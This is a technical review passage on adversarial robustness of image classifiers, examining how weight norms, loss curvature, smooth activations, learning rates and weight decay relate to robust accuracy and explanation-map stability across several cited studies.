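In a study of 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Xiao and colleagues multiplied the Frobenius norms of all the layers together. The product was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training in each design they compared, so the robustness of the adversarially trained networks did not come from smaller weights.

They chose this product because it appears in their theory. For a fully connected network, they proved that the difference between the loss on attacked training images and on attacked new images is limited by a quantity that grows in proportion to

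(B + ε) · h · √(l·ln l) · (M₁ ⋯ M_l) / √n

where B limits the size of the inputs, h is the width of the network, l is the number of layers, M₁ to M_l are limits on the layers' weight norms and n is the number of training examples. The bound is far too loose to predict the difference. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10 it exceeds 10⁹, while the difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1. It can at most suggest which quantities are worth measuring.

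The robust networks in the experiments had larger weights than the ordinary networks, which had no robustness, so their robustness did not come from small weights. Xiao and colleagues suggested that adversarial training has to enlarge the weights because a network with small weights cannot fit attacked training images. They said that confirming this hypothesis would need much larger experiments.

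Among adversarially trained networks, smaller weights were associated with less overfitting. As Xiao and colleagues raised λ in steps from 0.001 to 0.009, the weight norm fell steadily and the training error rose. The gap between training and test performance on attacked images was smallest when λ was between about 0.003 and 0.007. At λ = 0.009, both training and test errors reached 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 0.0005, which is well below the range that gave the smallest gap and close to the 0.00089 that Ghiasi and colleagues found best for fixed weight decay on CIFAR-10.

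A network can have a small gap between its accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images without being robust. The ordinary VGG-19 has no gap because it fails on both. Weight decay helps until the loss in fit outweighs the reduction in overfitting.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether enough weight decay would reduce the weights of an adversarially trained network to the level of an ordinarily trained one. They report a minimum weight norm of 6.01 × 10¹², at λ = 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. These figures seem to be the product of the layer norms divided by the margin, which is how far the correct class's score leads the others on the harder training images. The product alone kept falling beyond λ = 0.004, so its minimum could not be there.

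If so, part of the difference may come from the margin, because the ordinary networks had larger margins than the adversarially trained ones. The factor of about three is also a product over many layers. VGG networks have 11 to 19 layers with weights, so an increase of just 6 to 11 per cent in each layer's norm would produce it. The figures are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial training works by shrinking the weights, but they do not show that robust networks need much larger weights.

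Together with the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, these results give some support to the idea that curvature affects robustness independently of the weights. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly lowered the curvature of the loss in a ResNet-18, while adversarial training raised the weight norms of VGG networks. It therefore seems likely that a network can become more robust, and its loss less curved, while its weights grow. Measuring curvature and weight norms in the same network would be a much better test, especially since the two experiments used different designs and training procedures.

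### Smoothness in recent defences

Adversarial training remains the most common defence, and researchers have improved it since CURE. According to Xiao and colleagues, work published in 2020 and 2021 brought accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to about 60 per cent. Much of the later work uses smoothness to improve adversarial training rather than replace it.

One use is in fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each training image with a single step. Networks trained this way can suddenly learn to resist the one-step attack while losing their resistance to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. A nearly linear loss makes this less likely, because one step then finds a change almost as harmful as many steps would. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews such methods, including a 2020 penalty that encourages the gradients at an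 image and at a random nearby point to have similar directions, and ELLE, a 2024 method that reduces the computation needed for local linearity regularisation.

You and Lee's own method replaces the loss on the attacked image with an upper limit on it. Let f be the vector of class scores for the original image, f′ the vector for the attacked image and p the vector of predicted probabilities for the original image. Let y be a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The new loss is

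ℓ(f) + (f′ − f)·(p − y) + ¼‖f′ − f‖²

The first term is the loss on the original image. The second estimates how much the attack raises the loss, treating the loss as linear, and the third allows for curvature. The factor of one quarter is valid because the Hessian of the log-loss with respect to the scores never has an eigenvalue above one half.

Suppose there are two classes, the original scores are (2, 0) and the attacked scores are (1, 1), with the first class correct. The loss on the original image is 0.13, the second term is 0.24 and the third is 0.50, so the upper limit is 0.87. The actual loss on the attacked image is 0.69. Training on the upper limit therefore penalises the attack more heavily, and it keeps pushing the two sets of scores together. The limit can become too pessimistic once the network is fairly robust, so one version of the method gradually returns to the ordinary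 adversarial loss during training.

You and Lee report that their loss makes several existing fast methods more robust with little extra training time, and that the resulting networks have a smoother loss around each image, which they consider a likely reason for the improvement. However, the Hessian in their derivation describes how the loss curves with the class scores, not with the input. Their method does not penalise input curvature directly, so its success is only indirect support for doing so.

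Other recent work controls the parameter Hessian. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify ImageNet photographs. Their method, GRACE, trains a small set of added weights. It perturbs these weights during training so that the loss stays low when they change slightly, and it keeps the model's internal representations of original and attacked images similar.

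Chopra and colleagues compared GRACE with WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that keeps the weights close to their original values but does not train against attacks. The largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian was about half as large with GRACE as with WiSE-FT. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255, GRACE classified 22.4 per cent of the images correctly and WiSE-FT classified none correctly. They attribute WiSE-FT's failure to its sharper loss.

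The weights moved about equally far from their starting values in both models, by 9 per cent of their original norm with GRACE and 8 per cent with WiSE-FT. The overall size of the change therefore does not explain why only one model was robust. Only GRACE used attacked images in training, so flatness may not explain the difference either.

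## Does robustness follow when curvature is lowered by other means?

The Hessian penalty usually shrinks the weights as well as the curvature, so it is hard to tell which change protects the network. Changing the activation function, the layer design or the learning rate can also lower curvature. If robustness rises whenever curvature falls, regardless of the method, curvature is the likelier cause, but if robustness rises only when the weights shrink, curvature probably is not the cause.

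Lowering β in Dombrowski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment made explanation maps more stable with almost no change in the weights. Later work on low-curvature networks supports this result for gradient maps. Lower curvature did little to make predictions more robust unless the gradient was also small. One study also found that an activation that bends too gently did worse than one that bends moderately.

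### Networks designed for low curvature

Srinivas and colleagues built networks from layers that can bend or stretch their input only to a limited extent. They based this design on an upper bound on relative curvature that sums a contribution from each layer. Only the activations bend their input, but every layer can amplify that bending by stretching.

Softplus has a relative curvature of at most β, so a smaller β limits curvature more tightly, but it also raises the output for an input of 0. This output is ln 2/β, or 6.9 for β = 0.1, and the offset accumulates with depth. Passing 0 through 18 such functions in a row gives about 29. Centred softplus subtracts ln 2/β, so it maps 0 to 0. It approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β shrinks. Training adjusts β separately for each layer, and a penalty pushes it down.

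To limit stretching, the researchers divided each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Multiplying the original weights by a positive number then leaves the divided matrix unchanged, so weight decay cannot lower curvature by shrinking them. Batch normalisation can also stretch its input, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be small. Networks often failed to train when the researchers removed this stretching completely, so the researchers set an adjustable cap on it and penalised larger values of the cap.

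They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.0005 and attacked them with PGD, limiting the length of the whole input change to 0.2. The standard network used softplus with β = 1,000 to approximate ReLU. The gradient penalty adds the size of the loss gradient to the training loss.

| Training | Gradient norm | Relative curvature | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, attacked images (%) |
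|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 16.1 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4 | 16.2 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 38.1 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 45.0 |

The low-curvature design cut relative curvature to about a quarter of its original value but raised accuracy on attacked images by only 1.6 points. The gradient penalty raised that accuracy by 22 points. Once the gradient was small, lowering relative curvature from 89 to 25 added another 4.6 points. Lowering curvature therefore seems to improve predictions on attacked images, but mainly when the gradient is already small.

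A bound that Srinivas and colleagues derived had suggested a larger benefit. If the loss is nearly quadratic, an input change of length r can raise it by at most

r · ‖g‖ · (1 + ½rC)

where ‖g‖ is the norm of the loss gradient and C the relative curvature. Putting the average values for r = 0.2 into this formula gives a limit for the low-curvature network about a third of that for the standard one. A lower limit on the damage did not translate into much less actual damage. The attacks were also weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 out of 255 has a length of about 1.7, over eight times the limit here.

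The benefit for gradients was much clearer. Under random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1, the gradient of a low-curvature network changed about a tenth as much, relative to its own size, as that of a standard network. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the network with both methods had one-eleventh the relative curvature of the standard network. The test used random noise rather than a deliberate attack on the explanation.

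Smaller weights are unlikely to explain the lower curvature. The design fixes how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, though this might itself make the effective weights smaller than in a standard network. The network with ordinary softplus avoids that complication and had almost the same relative curvature. If it used the same λ as the others, as the description of the experiment implies, the difference comes from the activation. Srinivas and colleagues present this network as Dombrowski and colleagues' method, but it omits the Hessian penalty.

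Their measurements also show a weakness of penalties applied at the training images. In both the standard and low-curvature networks, the Hessian norm of the loss was more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, whereas relative curvature differed by only 3 per cent in the standard network and 13 per cent in the low-curvature one. A low Hessian norm during training may therefore partly reflect the network's confidence on images it has already learned.

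### When less curvature is worse

Yu and colleagues found that activations with a gentler bend sometimes made adversarially trained networks less robust, so robustness does not depend only on low curvature. They compared softplus, Swish (x/(1 + e^(−x)) in its basic form) and a third function derived from Swish, each with a parameter that sets the sharpness of its bend.

At the same parameter value, the three functions gave different accuracies under AutoAttack. Plotted against their largest second derivative, the accuracies nearly coincided up to a value of about 15. The best range mentioned earlier, 4 to 10, held for two network sizes, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three kinds of adversarial training. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8:

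| Activation | Largest second derivative | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.1 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.7 | 54.6 |
| ReLU | infinite at the kink | 85.2 | 51.4 |

Two other common activations, GELU and ELU, have similar second derivatives, but GELU was 8.6 points more accurate on attacked images, so the largest second derivative cannot be the only thing that affects robustness. Yu and colleagues also trained each setting only once, which makes small differences unreliable.

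For softplus, the best range corresponds to β between 16 and 40. Dombrowski and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 10, and without the Hessian penalty the lowest value gave the most stable explanation maps. Choosing β to stabilise explanations may therefore make it too low for robust predictions. The two experiments differ too much to give a precise trade-off, partly because the effect of a given β depends on the size of the signals entering the activation.

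The decline when the largest second derivative drops below about 4 probably occurs because nearly linear networks fit the data poorly. Networks trained without attacks also became less accurate on the original images below that value.

To explain the decline above 10, Yu and colleagues point to the parameter Hessian. For a squared loss, each of its diagonal entries is

(∂f/∂θ)² + (f − y) · ∂²f/∂θ²

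where θ is one weight, f the output and y the correct value. The activation's second derivative enters only through the last term, which vanishes as the error f − y goes to zero. They argue that errors stay large during adversarial training, but they measured the Hessian in networks trained without attacks, which usually fit their training images closely. The diagonal entries were indeed smallest between 4 and 10, but this is indirect evidence about the robust networks. They did not measure the input Hessian, so their results do not show how much curvature in the input a robust network can have.

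### Why a large learning rate might lower curvature

Mehrpanah and colleagues left the activation and the loss unchanged. They argue that a large learning rate keeps training out of regions where the parameter Hessian is large, and that this also limits curvature with respect to the input.

The first part of the argument concerns stability. If the training loss has curvature S along some direction in weight space, each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − αS. When S is greater than 2/α, training moves away from the minimum. This limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5. Training is at the edge of stability when S stays near this limit.

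The second part links weights to inputs. An input change δ alters the sums in the first layer by Wδ, where W is the layer's weight matrix. A change to the weights no larger than ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖ could produce the same effect. A network that responds little to small changes in its weights must therefore also respond little to small changes in its input. The link is tighter when the weights are smaller. Adding up the contributions of all the layers gives

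c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² / (‖θₗ‖² · ‖∇hₗ₋₁‖²)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the signal entering layer l, ∇hₗ₋₁ is its derivative with respect to the network's input, and θₗ is the layer's weights. Together, the two parts imply that input curvature is at most about T/c, and T is at most 2/α, where T is the sum of the eigenvalues of the part of the parameter Hessian built from first derivatives.

According to Proposition 1 from an earlier section, a larger learning rate tends to lower the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proposition assumes stable training close to convergence, a constant learning rate, a loss with second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs, and a value of c that does not fall as the learning rate rises.

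The last assumption is crucial. Consider a network that computes w₂w₁x and is trained to map an input of 1 to an output of 1. With a squared loss, the weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both fit perfectly. The largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian is 200 for the first pair and 4 for the second, so a learning rate of 0.1 rules out the first pair and allows the second. But both pairs compute the same function. Moving from the first pair to the second reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of 50, but it also reduces c by the same factor, from 100 to 2, so the input-side limit does not change.

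Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found that c rose with the learning rate near convergence. The weight norms are in the denominator of c, so it may have risen partly because the weights shrank. They do not report the norms separately.

The proof also has a gap. Lowering the upper limit on curvature does not mean that curvature falls, since it may already have been far below the old limit. The proof relies on curvature getting closer to its limit as the learning rate rises, but that works against the conclusion. If the limit falls from 20 to 10 and the distance to it falls from 18 to 5, curvature rises from 2 to 5. The proposition is better read as a reason to expect an effect, which experiments then have to confirm.

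Even if the proof were complete, it would leave out the second derivatives of the class scores, as an earlier section explained. The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues acts on these derivatives. The curvature that the proof does cover depends mainly on the size of the gradients.

### Comparing learning rates with explicit methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each of 500 images, they searched for a small input change that turned the gradient map as far as possible. They scaled the maps from before and after the change to length 1 and measured the distance between them, so shrinking the gradient could not improve the result. A distance of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

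The comparison included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then trains the network to keep the loss low at those changed weights. This directly flattens the loss in weight space. The researchers call the "gradient penalty" explicit curvature regularisation, but it penalises the size of the input gradient.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Map change, ResNet-50 | Map change, ViT-B/16 |
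|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77 | 67 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83 | 73 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 | 74 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 68 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| SAM | 79 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation during training | 75 | 63 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation added afterwards | 10 | 59 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The high learning rate matched the gradient penalty without its extra training time. In the ViT, a single high rate made training unstable, so the last layer used a rate ten times lower than the other layers. A stable map is not enough on its own. In the final row, replacing ReLU with softplus in the trained ResNet-50 made its maps almost perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing.

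The comparison favoured the high learning rate. That rate was 0.5 on the ResNet-50, while every other method used 0.005, partly because several failed to train at higher rates. The baseline's lower accuracy suggests that 0.005 was a poor choice for ordinary training. Adversarial training also used very small input changes, with a limit of 0.0001 for the ResNet-50, so the table is weak evidence of how adversarial training performs at its usual strength.

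Results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. With a ResNet-18, the high learning rate reduced the map change from 0.35 to 0.24 and softplus reduced it to 0.08, but it rose to 0.45 with SAM and 0.57 with the gradient penalty. If flatness in weight space were enough to stabilise explanations, SAM should have helped here too, unless it failed to flatten the loss. On Imagenette, SAM matched the high learning rate against random noise (0.15 for both on the ResNet-50) but was much worse against the deliberate attack.

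### Why the benefit does not carry over to attention maps

Attention maps, the transformer explanations mentioned earlier, are not derivatives of the output, so the bound on gradient maps does not apply to them. In the usual design, a softmax function makes the attention weights positive and scales them to sum to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of an attention map depends on its entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread. An attacker has little room to change the maps if the network can produce only nearly even ones, but can move the attention elsewhere if the network can concentrate it on a few patches. A larger learning rate tends to increase the weights that compute attention, which allows more concentrated maps.

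On Imagenette, the high learning rate made gradient maps more stable but several kinds of attention map less stable:

| Attention map | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, high rate | No normalisation, low rate | No normalisation, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
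| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Rollout and flow trace attention through successive layers. The gradient penalty also made most of the softmax maps less stable. When the researchers replaced the normalisation with GELU, the high learning rate improved three of the five maps. Other activations did not show this benefit, so removing the normalisation is not enough by itself.

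The results with softmax were also mixed. On CIFAR-10, the high rate made three of the five softmax maps more stable, and the change in the last layer's map fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Lower curvature can therefore protect a gradient map without protecting another explanation of the same prediction.

### Weight decay acts on the same route

Weight decay also changes the parameter Hessian, so comparing learning rates can mislead if weight decay differs between the runs. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. In ordinary training, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/α, where α is the learning rate, and then fluctuate around that level. Weight decay slowed the rise in both fully connected and convolutional networks.

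In the fully connected networks, strong weight decay also made sharpness settle at a lower level. With a learning rate of α = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, a simple calculation predicts a level of 2/α − λ, or 99.98, but sharpness settled at about 80. In the convolutional networks, sharpness stayed near the predicted level, and weight decay mainly reduced its fluctuations.

Saether and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which weight decay pulls the weights. It pulls them all towards zero, which in some networks also lowers sharpness. Sharpness settles below its usual level once this pull is stronger than the tendency of ordinary training to raise it. In the convolutional network they examined, the pull never became strong enough. Where sharpness did settle lower, training still showed signs of the edge of stability, such as a loss that sometimes rose from one step to the next. A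 sharpness below 2/α therefore does not prove that training has become stable.

Weight decay can lower the limit T/c both by reducing T and by shrinking the weights, which raises c. If it reduced T by 20 per cent and every layer's weight norm by 10 per cent, while the signals in c stayed the same, the limit on input curvature would fall by 35 per cent at the same learning rate. These figures are only illustrative, because Saether and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue rather than the sum.

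Weight decay can also remove the choice between sharp and flat solutions that the learning-rate argument depends on. In the two-weight network above, the best solutions under weight decay have weights of equal size, which rules out (10, 0.1). Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved a more general result for deep linear networks with a squared loss. For almost every target, each layer has the same weight norm in all the best solutions. When every layer is a single weight, the parameter Hessian also has the same eigenvalues at all these solutions, so a larger learning rate cannot favour a flatter one. Networks with nonlinear activations may behave differently.

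Mehrpanah and colleagues set weight decay to zero in all the runs they list, so the greater stability at high learning rates did not come from a larger λ. They add that weight decay affected curvature much less than the learning rate did, but they give no figures. Without weight norms for the ResNet-50 and the ViT, smaller weights can't be ruled out as an explanation. In the ResNet-50, however, a higher learning rate without weight decay may have made the weights larger. That network normally uses batch normalisation, and in a normalised layer the loss gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each plain gradient step increases their norm.
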